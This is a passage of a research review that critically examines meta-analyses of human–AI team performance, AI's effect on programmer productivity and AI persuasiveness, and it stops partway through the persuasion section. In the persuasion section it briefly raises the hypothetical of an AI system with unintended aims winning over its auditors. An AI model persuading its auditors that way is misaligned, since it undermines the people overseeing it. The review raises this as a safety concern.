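The best evidence for a positive effect may come from mathematics. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continuously updated review, finds an effect of 0.50 after correcting for publication bias with RoBMA, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72. The method therefore does not reduce every positive effect to zero. Studies of a single subject may also be easier to compare consistently than a mixture of essay writing, medicine and translation.

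The choice of comparison can also change what counts as success. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled 41 studies of 4,813 students to test whether AI feedback was better than human feedback. The average effect favoured AI by 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the difference was not significant. AI feedback can still be useful if it only matches a teacher's, because it takes much less of the teacher's time. The interval includes a slight disadvantage for AI but rules out a large average one, provided that the published studies are a fair sample of all those carried out.

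## Human–AI teams: one set of experiments, two readings

The choice of comparison matters just as much when a person and an AI system do a task together. For example, when a doctor reads a scan with an AI's suggestion, a researcher can compare the doctor's accuracy with that of unaided doctors or of the AI alone. The assisted doctor is often more accurate than unaided doctors, but often no more accurate than the AI alone.

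Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that allow both comparisons. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To qualify, an experiment had to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together. That rule excluded much of the early research on generative AI, because few of those studies tested the AI alone. When a paper gave its results only as a graph, they asked its authors for the numbers, and if nobody replied they used software to estimate the values from the graph. Leaving out these estimates changed the averages very little.

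### Many effects from one experiment

The 370 effects are not all independent. An experiment that compares three versions of an AI assistant with the same unaided control group produces three effects. If that group happens to do badly, all three versions look better than they are, and an ordinary random-effects analysis counts the same chance result three times.

Suppose one experiment yields ten effect sizes of 0.9 and another yields a single effect size of 0.1. An analyst who treats them as eleven equally precise, independent results gets an average of 0.83. But if the ten come from the same people doing nearly the same thing, there are only two independent results, and an average near 0.5 is fairer.

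Vaccaro and colleagues handled this with a three-level model, which separates chance error in each effect, real differences between effects from the same experiment, and real differences between experiments. The more closely the effects within an experiment agree, the more the model treats them as one result. They also calculated standard errors that allow for shared control groups. The model still treats two experiments from the same paper as independent, so they repeated the analysis with effects grouped by paper, and the averages moved by only 0.01.

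### Two baselines

Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish human augmentation, in which the team does better than the human alone, from human–AI synergy, in which the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. To measure synergy, they compare the team with the human or the AI, whichever scored higher alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate how the outcomes differ with two tasks from an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds.

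| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people a great deal with the hotel reviews, but the AI alone was more accurate than people using it.

Across all the experiments, augmentation was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Teams outperformed the AI alone by 0.30 on average, though the interval just includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62). Teams can outperform both the human alone and the AI alone on average and still do worse than the better of the two, because the better one is the AI in some experiments and the human in others. Where the two are close, chance partly decides which scores higher, so choosing the higher scorer afterwards slightly overstates the baseline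 for synergy.

Which outcome matters depends on the decision. A hospital that must by law have a doctor sign every diagnosis needs to know about augmentation, while a firm that is free to automate the task needs to know about synergy.

Neither average predicts a particular case well. The variances that Vaccaro and colleagues report imply a prediction interval of about −2.4 to 1.9 for synergy and −0.6 to 1.9 for augmentation. If the true effects follow a normal curve, about 42% would show synergy. In the raw data, 140 (44%) of the 315 effects that measured accuracy on decision tasks were positive.

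The evidence for augmentation also shows more signs of publication bias. Egger's test showed no asymmetry for synergy, but for augmentation, effects were clearly larger in smaller experiments, with a slope of 1.96. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals tend to look for an improvement over the unaided human. An experiment that shows none may therefore be harder to publish, whereas few people were looking for synergy.

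### Good news and bad news

The two averages let people cite the same article for opposite purposes. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, gives both. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the synergy loss against the common claim that keeping a human in the loop automatically improves performance. It does so fairly, because it names the baseline and adds that teams did gain where the AI was not the stronger partner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives both values and both baselines in a single sentence.

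Citing the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues without its baseline can mislead readers. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write that many studies find no improvement over the unaided human, or a decline, and list the meta-analysis among them as showing that teams "on average perform worse". A reader would conclude that AI assistance makes people worse at their tasks, but the meta-analysis found that people with AI assistance outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations.

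The positive results have also been exaggerated. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, classes content creation as a proven case of positive synergy and quotes the claim that teams were "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently". That wording matches MIT's press release, but the journal article's estimate for content creation is 0.19, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

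### What went with better or worse teams

That estimate comes from the moderator analysis, which produced the most cited findings after the two averages.

| Experiments | Effects | Synergy (95% interval) | Augmentation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
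| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |

In decision tasks, people chose from a set of options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues directly tested the difference in synergy between the two and found it significant (p = 0.006). This supports the claim that teams did better at creation than at decisions, relative to the stronger partner, but it doesn't establish that they beat the stronger partner at creation.

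The gap between the first two rows is much larger. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Participants knew enough to overrule the AI in the right places with bird pictures, but not with hotel reviews.

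Kong and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. In their mathematical model, a rational person who sees the AI's evidence is always at least as accurate as either partner alone, so any loss must come from how people use the advice. They applied this model to a dataset in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, although workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two language models tested, the AI alone still beat the team. Trusting its advice the right amount would have recovered only about 2.6 points.

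The two moderators, task type and which partner was better alone, may partly measure the same thing. The team beat the AI alone by 1.07 in creation tasks and by 0.22 in decision tasks. In creation tasks it beat the human alone by only 0.52, so the AI was probably the weaker partner in most of those experiments, which all date from before mid-2023. If so, the advantage of creation tasks would shrink as the systems improved. Vaccaro and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each moderator, so their results cannot show which of the two matters. They preregistered task type as a moderator, but not which partner was better alone.

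Several intensively studied features made no detectable difference to synergy. It was −0.25 when the AI explained its advice and −0.21 when it did not, and telling people how confident the AI was didn't clearly help either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers "de-emphasize this line of inquiry".

### What the referees disputed

The moderator analysis exists partly because a referee asked for one. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the published file of reports and replies, covers an earlier manuscript with a different title. That version reviewed only 25 papers, scored teams by a ratio of average performances, and added experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3. The journal declined it in May 2023. One referee advised cutting the GPT-3 work, playing down the ratio and analysing which features of experiments were associated with successful teams.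 Vaccaro and colleagues did all three. When they ran their larger search that July, they already knew that their first 25 papers had shown little benefit.

Another referee doubted that average performance was the right measure. Hospitals and courts keep people involved, the referee argued, because they fear rare errors, and an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system. A human checker slows the AI down and may lower its average score but still prevent a disaster. In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues recommended measures that account for how much harm different errors do, and argued that augmentation suits such high-stakes settings. The first reply is sensible but adds no evidence. The second is weaker, because augmentation is also a difference between averages. Neither −0.23 nor 0.64 shows whether a person would catch the one dangerous answer in a thousand, and catching such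 answers is the main reason for human oversight.

The revised manuscript called the two outcomes "strong synergy" and "weak synergy". The referee who had asked for the moderators objected that weak synergy, which meant beating an unaided human, was a low bar: "Technically this is true of using Google too. And Word." Vaccaro and colleagues renamed it "augmentation", which probably prevented a good deal of confusion. A new referee asked for separate results depending on whether the human or the AI was stronger, because pooling them "masks important information", and Vaccaro and colleagues put these in the supplement.

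Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct the augmentation estimate for publication bias, arguing that corrections can overshoot and distort results. The same newcomer approved of this decision. The risk is real with this much heterogeneity, but they could have warned readers that 0.64 is probably too high by reporting a corrected figure alongside the original.

### Did participants learn whether they were right?

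Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) thought the synergy result had more to do with the experiments than with people. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, they went back to all 74 studies and coded features that help or hinder learning. In the typical study, participants answered 30 questions with an AI's advice in one session, without practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants whether their answers were right, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effects.

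They then compared synergy in studies with and without such feedback, using the model-averaging method that Bartoš developed for correcting publication bias.

| Studies | Effects | Synergy | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17.14 |
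| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.02 |

The Bayes factors here measure how many times better the data fit a nonzero effect than no effect. From even odds, a factor of 1.4 raises the probability of an effect to 58%, a factor of 4 to 80%, and a factor of 17 to about 94%. A factor of 0.92 barely changes it. The only strong result of the four is therefore that teams did worse than the better partner when the AI gave explanations and participants got no feedback on whether they were right. The result a designer would care about most, a gain of 0.30 with both explanations and feedback, has an interval that extends down to −0.18.

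Testing whether feedback makes a difference is separate from testing whether each group's effect is zero. Across all the studies, the Bayes factor for feedback as a moderator was 2.36, which would raise a 50% prior probability that feedback matters to 70%. Among studies with explanations it was 21, which would raise the same 50% to about 95%. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This is plausible, because an explanation may make bad advice more convincing if people never learn that the advice was bad.

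The factor of 21 is based on little evidence. Only four of the ten feedback studies included AI explanations, so the 24 effects in the last row come from at most four papers. One paper, in which people judged beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school test questions, supplied at least 36 of the 98 effects with feedback. A three-level model can account for this dependence among effects, but it can't make up for the lack of variety in the studies. Among studies without explanations, the factor for feedback was 0.59, which is inconclusive. Comparing a strong result with an inconclusive one doesn't test whether the two subsets differ. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effects with explanations, while the supplement to the original meta-analysis has 142.

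No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding each of the original moderators to the analysis in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 models. This rules out a few simple alternative explanations, but not combinations of them or features that nobody coded.

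Berger and colleagues proposed feedback as a moderator after the original result, when the data were already public. In their reply to the referees, Vaccaro and colleagues had named five papers with evidence of synergy, and four of those are among the ten feedback studies. That overlap is expected if feedback works, but anyone who knew the field's best-known successes could have noticed the pattern before running a regression. The same 74 papers therefore cannot serve as an independent test of the feedback hypothesis.

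Some of the limitations could hide a benefit. Most studies report only average performance over all the questions, which combines later answers with those participants gave before they had learned anything. In three datasets with question-by-question records, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to rely more on a better-performing AI only where the task gave them useful clues. They accept that feedback in real work can be late or unreliable, which makes learning harder. A doctor may never hear how a patient fared, for example, whereas someone screening baggage in an experiment can find out at once what was in the bag.

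The two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest. Berger and colleagues accept the average effect of −0.23 in past experiments but dispute what it implies for other possible experiments. No re-analysis can settle that, because all 370 effects come from laboratory or online settings, only four involve tasks that researchers divided between human and AI in advance, and 65 come from experiments with a simulated AI.

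A moderator analysis is useful for choosing what to test, but it can't adequately replace a direct experiment. The direct test of the feedback hypothesis would be a single experiment on one task with one AI system. Researchers would randomly assign participants to get explanations, feedback, both or neither, run the AI alone for comparison, and score the later questions separately from the early ones.

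### Newer systems

The 370 effects also come from studies of old technology. The search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and at least 107 of the effects involved simple machine-learning models rather than deep learning. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise more capable AI, mentions that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. An optimist could read the trend as teams learning to work together.

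The next synthesis did not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers, using only experiments with generative AI. Almost none of the papers were in the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing the experiments that fitted the model worst changed synergy to −0.20. The loss can be large. In one trial described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

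AI agents did most of the work for the new synthesis, from searching to extracting the numbers, and the pipeline reruns as new papers appear. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues did the human checks themselves, on 30 papers at each stage, and they call for larger independent audits.

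The pipeline accepts only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it cannot correct for bias from journals rejecting studies. Egger's test again found funnel-plot asymmetry for augmentation. The initial search also included experiments from several reviews of ChatGPT in education. An experiment in which students kept the chatbot during the test is poor evidence about learning but can be sound evidence about augmentation.

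The moderators in the newer analysis partly match those in the older one. People gained more from AI when it was the stronger partner, and in creation tasks, humans alone and AI alone now performed about equally. Experiments in which human and AI handled different parts of a task showed more synergy than the others (p = 0.031). The 2024 estimate was in the same direction, but it was based on only four effects, with an average of 0.22 and an interval of −0.42 to 0.87. Because the two analyses share little data, finding the pattern in both makes it more credible.

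This still doesn't prove that dividing the work causes the gain, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap between experiments. In their qualitative review, *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler identify 24 factors that affect how such teams perform and argue that many depend on one another.

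Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, about 9%, come from comparisons that included the AI working alone. The other experiments can show that a chatbot helped people, but not whether people using the chatbot did better than the chatbot alone. For many tasks, researchers could test this with little extra effort by giving the AI the same questions to answer by itself.

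## Programming with AI: why laboratory and workplace results differ

Studies disagree on whether AI makes programmers more or less productive. In an early experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, which found that developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. In July 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

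### METR's trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could also choose to work without AI. They reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after another developer reviewed the work.

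The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Tasks done with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the AI tasks were slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that. The developers had forecast that AI would shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

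Defining tasks before randomly assigning them avoids a distortion that affects studies that count output. A developer using AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or split one change into several, and so appear more productive. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code on AI tasks for each hour the work was forecast to take. A study that counted lines per hour actually worked would have reported a productivity gain of roughly 24% from the same tasks.

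Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was often unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The trial was too small to test each explanation separately, but they fit Becker and colleagues' view that the same tools could greatly help someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

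### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval: 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). They call this very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up, because a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of surveyed developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

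If AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's equally long tasks and 60% on the other half, the average saving is about 33%. But if the developer submits only the tasks with the 5% saving, the trial measures 5%. METR therefore considers its estimates to be probably a lower bound.

That argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up, but in the first trial they were wrong about the overall effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% across the whole sample. Developers' expectations had some predictive value, but the difference is modest. The tasks they withheld may have been more extreme than any they submitted.

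METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Other problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers ran AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks in the no-AI condition.

People have exaggerated both the follow-up's evidence for a speedup and its selection problem. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented it as evidence of an 18% boost. That figure came from ten people, and its interval includes a slowdown. But Bowley's explanation that developers "won't work without" AI goes further than METR, which judged that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. METR also thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early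 2026 than a year earlier.

The alternatives that METR is considering have drawbacks too. Randomly assigning developers instead of tasks would make it harder for them to withhold tasks, but more people would refuse to take part. Setting everyone a fixed task would bring back the artificial exercises that the first trial avoided. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI, rather than how much faster they work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much, though METR doubts that the gain is this large. One reason for doubt is that developers in the first trial believed they were faster with AI when they were slower.

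### Fourteen studies in three settings

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, by Sebastian Maier and colleagues, includes both Peng's experiment and METR's first trial. The researchers preregistered the analysis, found 10,115 records in four databases and kept 23 studies. The average effect on productivity, based on 16 effects from 14 studies, was g = 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58).

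Maier and colleagues report an I² of 99% and a tau² of 0.22. The formula given earlier gives an I² of 93% for their Q of 206, but statistical software often calculates I² from tau² instead. They report no prediction interval, but their figures imply one of about −0.7 to 1.4. If the true effects follow a normal curve, roughly a quarter are negative, so a slowdown like the one METR found is not an anomaly.

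The setting of a study explained about 36% of the heterogeneity (p = 0.005).

| Setting | Studies | Effects | Average g | What the effects measure | Effects at higher risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 7 | 0.73 | Time (7) | 7 |
| Enterprise | 3 | 4 | 0.19 | Time (1), commits (2), lines of code (1) | 2 |
| Open source | 4 | 5 | 0.01 | Time (1), commits (4) | 1 |

Laboratory and workplace results may differ because laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, while real projects involve old code, colleagues and quality checks. METR's evidence about large, familiar projects supports this explanation. But in this pool, setting overlaps with almost every other difference between the studies. All the laboratory experimenters timed their participants, and Maier and colleagues rated every effect from those experiments at high risk of bias. They also classified developers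 in the open-source and company studies as experienced, whereas the laboratory studies used students or mixed groups. They tested each moderator separately, so the analysis can't show which of these differences matters.

Researchers also differ on which studies count as workplace studies. Maier and colleagues count a trial by Elise Paradis and colleagues, which measured a 21% speed-up, as an enterprise study because it took place in a company. Becker and colleagues group the trial with Peng's experiment because its participants worked on an artificial task.

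Effects at lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 (−0.29 to 0.45) and those at higher risk 0.50 (0.19 to 0.80). The difference was not significant (p = 0.089), and Maier and colleagues conclude that their findings are robust regardless of study quality. That doesn't follow, because the gap of 0.42 is larger than the overall average effect and a test on 16 effects can easily miss a real difference. None of the lower-risk effects comes from a laboratory, so nobody can tell from this pool whether a careful laboratory experiment would also find a large gain.

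The small averages outside the laboratory are uncertain too. The p-value for enterprise studies, 0.448, implies a confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.7, which ranges from a loss to a gain almost as large as the laboratory average. Setting explains only 36% of the variance between studies (tau²), which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.37 between the true effects of studies in the same kind of setting.

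Maier and colleagues write that their evidence "counters the notion that current GenAI tools are ineffective in practice", and cite METR's trial for that notion. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, had explicitly warned against drawing that conclusion from it. An open-source average of 0.01 doesn't contradict METR's trial either.

### Three measures pooled as one

Nine of the 14 productivity studies measured how long a task took, four counted commits (saved changes to the code), and one counted lines of code. Maier and colleagues pooled all of these as measures of productivity. They avoided lines of code where a study offered another measure, because AI can inflate the count with comments and redundant code. Commits are a better measure but still ambiguous, since a developer who makes more of them may be doing more work, working longer hours or saving changes in smaller pieces.

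The same time saving can also give different values of Hedges' g in different settings. Suppose AI cuts 20 minutes from a task. If volunteers all do the same exercise, their completion times might have a standard deviation of 25 minutes, which gives a g of 0.8. Real tasks vary far more, and if their standard deviation is 100 minutes, the same saving gives a g of 0.2. For some observational studies, Maier and colleagues had to use a standard deviation that included lasting differences between developers or projects, and they acknowledge that this makes the effects look smaller. Part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.01 may therefore come from the unit of measurement. Comparing percentage changes in time, where studies report them, would avoid this problem.

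The choice of outcome matters even more for learning to program. Across 11 effects from 10 studies, students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 higher in exams, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.47. The average was 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28) in the three effects where students could use AI in the exam, and −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24) in the other eight. This difference was significant (p = 0.007) and explained about 45% of the heterogeneity. Only the eight results from exams taken without AI are evidence about what students learned. They show no benefit on average, though the interval is also consistent with a small gain or loss.

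### Missing studies or different studies

For productivity, the two checks for publication bias seemed to disagree. In Egger's regression, less precise studies reported larger effects (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. Maier and colleagues infer that the asymmetry across studies does not reflect systematic suppression of null results and may come from real differences between the studies.

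The funnel plot's asymmetry may come from the difference between laboratory and workplace studies. Laboratory experiments are usually much smaller than studies of whole companies or hundreds of projects, and here they also found larger effects, which would produce the asymmetry even if every study had been published. But trim-and-fill can't rule out missing studies, because large differences between studies can hide the gap it looks for. Checking for asymmetry within each setting would be more useful, but seven laboratory effects are too few for that.

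Some evidence is missing. Maier and colleagues excluded 29 reports that gave insufficient statistics, more than the 23 studies they kept. They emailed requests for the missing numbers from studies that otherwise qualified, but received none. More than half of the productivity studies were preprints, which reduces journals' influence over which results appear, but researchers can also decide not to write up a disappointing experiment.

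### Did better models bring larger gains?

In a cumulative meta-analysis, the analyst adds studies in order of publication and recalculates the average effect after each one. Maier and colleagues found that the average remained stable, settling at 0.33, even though AI models improved greatly between 2022 and 2025. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains.

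A cumulative average responds slowly because it always includes the old studies. If the first twelve effects averaged 0.3 and the latest four averaged 0.6, the cumulative average would rise only to about 0.38. The mix of settings also changed. All three studies from 2022 and 2023 were laboratory experiments, compared with three of the seven from 2024 and one of the four from 2025. The other three from 2025 were open-source studies, the setting with the smallest gains. If the effect in each setting had stayed at its overall average, this change in mix would have lowered a simple running average from 0.73 in 2023 to 0.43 in 2024 and 0.37 in 2025. Gains within settings could therefore have grown even if the cumulative average stayed flat, though with so few studies a year the flat line could also be due to chance.

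The year of publication is also a poor guide to which model was used. One 2025 paper studied Copilot running on GPT-3 (released in 2020), while METR's developers were using Claude Sonnet that same year. Maier and colleagues had planned to test the underlying model as a moderator, which would have addressed their suggestion directly. They dropped the test because the models varied so much and several papers didn't name the model used.

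A more direct test is to change the model while the people stay the same. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, measuring the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within seven days. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on this share was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Across five other model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

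These results fit the suggestion that capability matters little, but the merge rate had almost no room to rise. Before Fable 5 was released, its future users were already merging 93% of their pull requests, so they could gain at most 7 points, and the interval includes gains of more than half that. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the author was satisfied, but not how long the work took or how good it was.

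Hua also counted merged pull requests per week, a measure with no upper limit, and found a change of +2.4% after upgrades (−4.9% to 10.2%). A large increase in the number of code changes is therefore unlikely, though developers could have finished the same changes sooner. However, Hua notes that one study in Maier and colleagues' pool found more contributions to open-source Python packages after Copilot's model upgrade in June 2022.

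### Agents in company workplaces

Maier and colleagues' search ended in December 2025, before companies widely adopted agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. Newer evidence comes mostly from company records. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. By the end of April they had merged 24% more pull requests (14.5% to 33.7%) than a statistical model predicted from colleagues who used neither tool. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared within three months.

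The engineers at Microsoft chose to adopt the tools, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the statistical model did not control for. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the model as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, which is reassuring. They also disclose that their employer sells AI tools and owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. This matters most for their finding that engineers gained about twice as much from Copilot CLI as from Claude Code.

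*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers until April 2026 at another company, where management set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company came close to that target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The gain came mostly from projects begun since 2022 and was barely present in older ones, which fits METR's finding about large, mature codebases. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

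AI increases the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they finish. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished work items rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out one above 12%. The items did not seem to have become longer, based on a machine-learning model's predictions from their content. Code reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which developers with AI increased their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software.

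Laboratory and workplace results may also differ because they cover different amounts of the work. An experimenter who times a programming exercise measures one step, while a company sees the result only after colleagues have checked the code and put it into use. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to finish a feature, halving it shortens the whole job by 20%, or by less if reviewers then have more to read. Both kinds of study could therefore be accurate and still report very different gains.

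The evidence on quality is less consistent. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and more often approved them without comment, yet developers did not reverse or repair merged changes more often than before. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than productivity. The Faros data cover far more developers but do not show whether AI caused the increases.

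## AI persuasion: too few studies for many explanations

In the programming studies, setting overlapped with almost every other difference between the experiments. Research on AI persuasion has the same problem with even fewer studies, and its findings matter for safety. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that campaigns and states with highly persuasive AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case, and that a shortage of workers would no longer hold back propagandists and scammers. An AI system with aims its developers never intended might also win over its auditors. These dangers would be greater if AI persuaded better than people do, but reviewers who pooled the experiments found no such advantage.

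Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 randomised experiments, with 53,977 participants in total, and found AI as persuasive as humans overall. They included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so the result isn't specific to language models.

### Seven studies and an average near zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked the same question about language models alone. They searched five databases up to May 2025 for papers with a word for persuasion and a word for AI in the title, and included only experiments that directly compared a model's persuasion with that of people. The search found 199 records, 112 after removing duplicates. They read 49 papers in full and rejected 38 because of their design. Another four lacked the necessary statistics,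 which their authors did not supply when asked. That left seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes.

The four lost papers are more than a third of the eleven that otherwise qualified. If each had contributed one effect of 0.2, a simple average would have risen only from 0.02 to about 0.07. Losing them hurts the search for moderators more, because that search depends on the number of studies.

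The pooled effect was g = 0.02 (−0.048 to 0.093), where a positive value means that AI was more persuasive. AI and people were therefore about equally persuasive on average, though both may have been very persuasive. I² was 76%. Hölbling and colleagues give no prediction interval, but their figures imply one of roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so AI could be noticeably more or less persuasive than people in the next study. The average also depends on which studies are included. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), which reran the review automatically and involved two of the same researchers, found an effect of 0.14, with an interval that excludes zero.

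Five of the 12 effects come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four from GPT-4 and three from Claude 3.5 or 3.7. An average over such different systems doesn't describe any one of them. Six old effects of −0.15 and six recent ones of 0.19 would also average 0.02, but anyone worried about current systems would need the 0.19. Hölbling and colleagues found signs of such a trend in their cumulative meta-analysis. AI was slightly less persuasive than people in the early studies, and later studies brought the average difference up to about zero. They caution that researchers had meanwhile switched from single messages to conversations, which could also have caused the rise.

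### Six parameters for seven studies

Hölbling and colleagues tested three moderators: the AI model, the format (a single "one-shot" message or a dialogue) and the topic. None was significant when tested alone, with p-values of 0.60 for model, 0.53 for format and 0.34 for topic. They then put all three into one equation, which accounted for 82% of the variance between studies:

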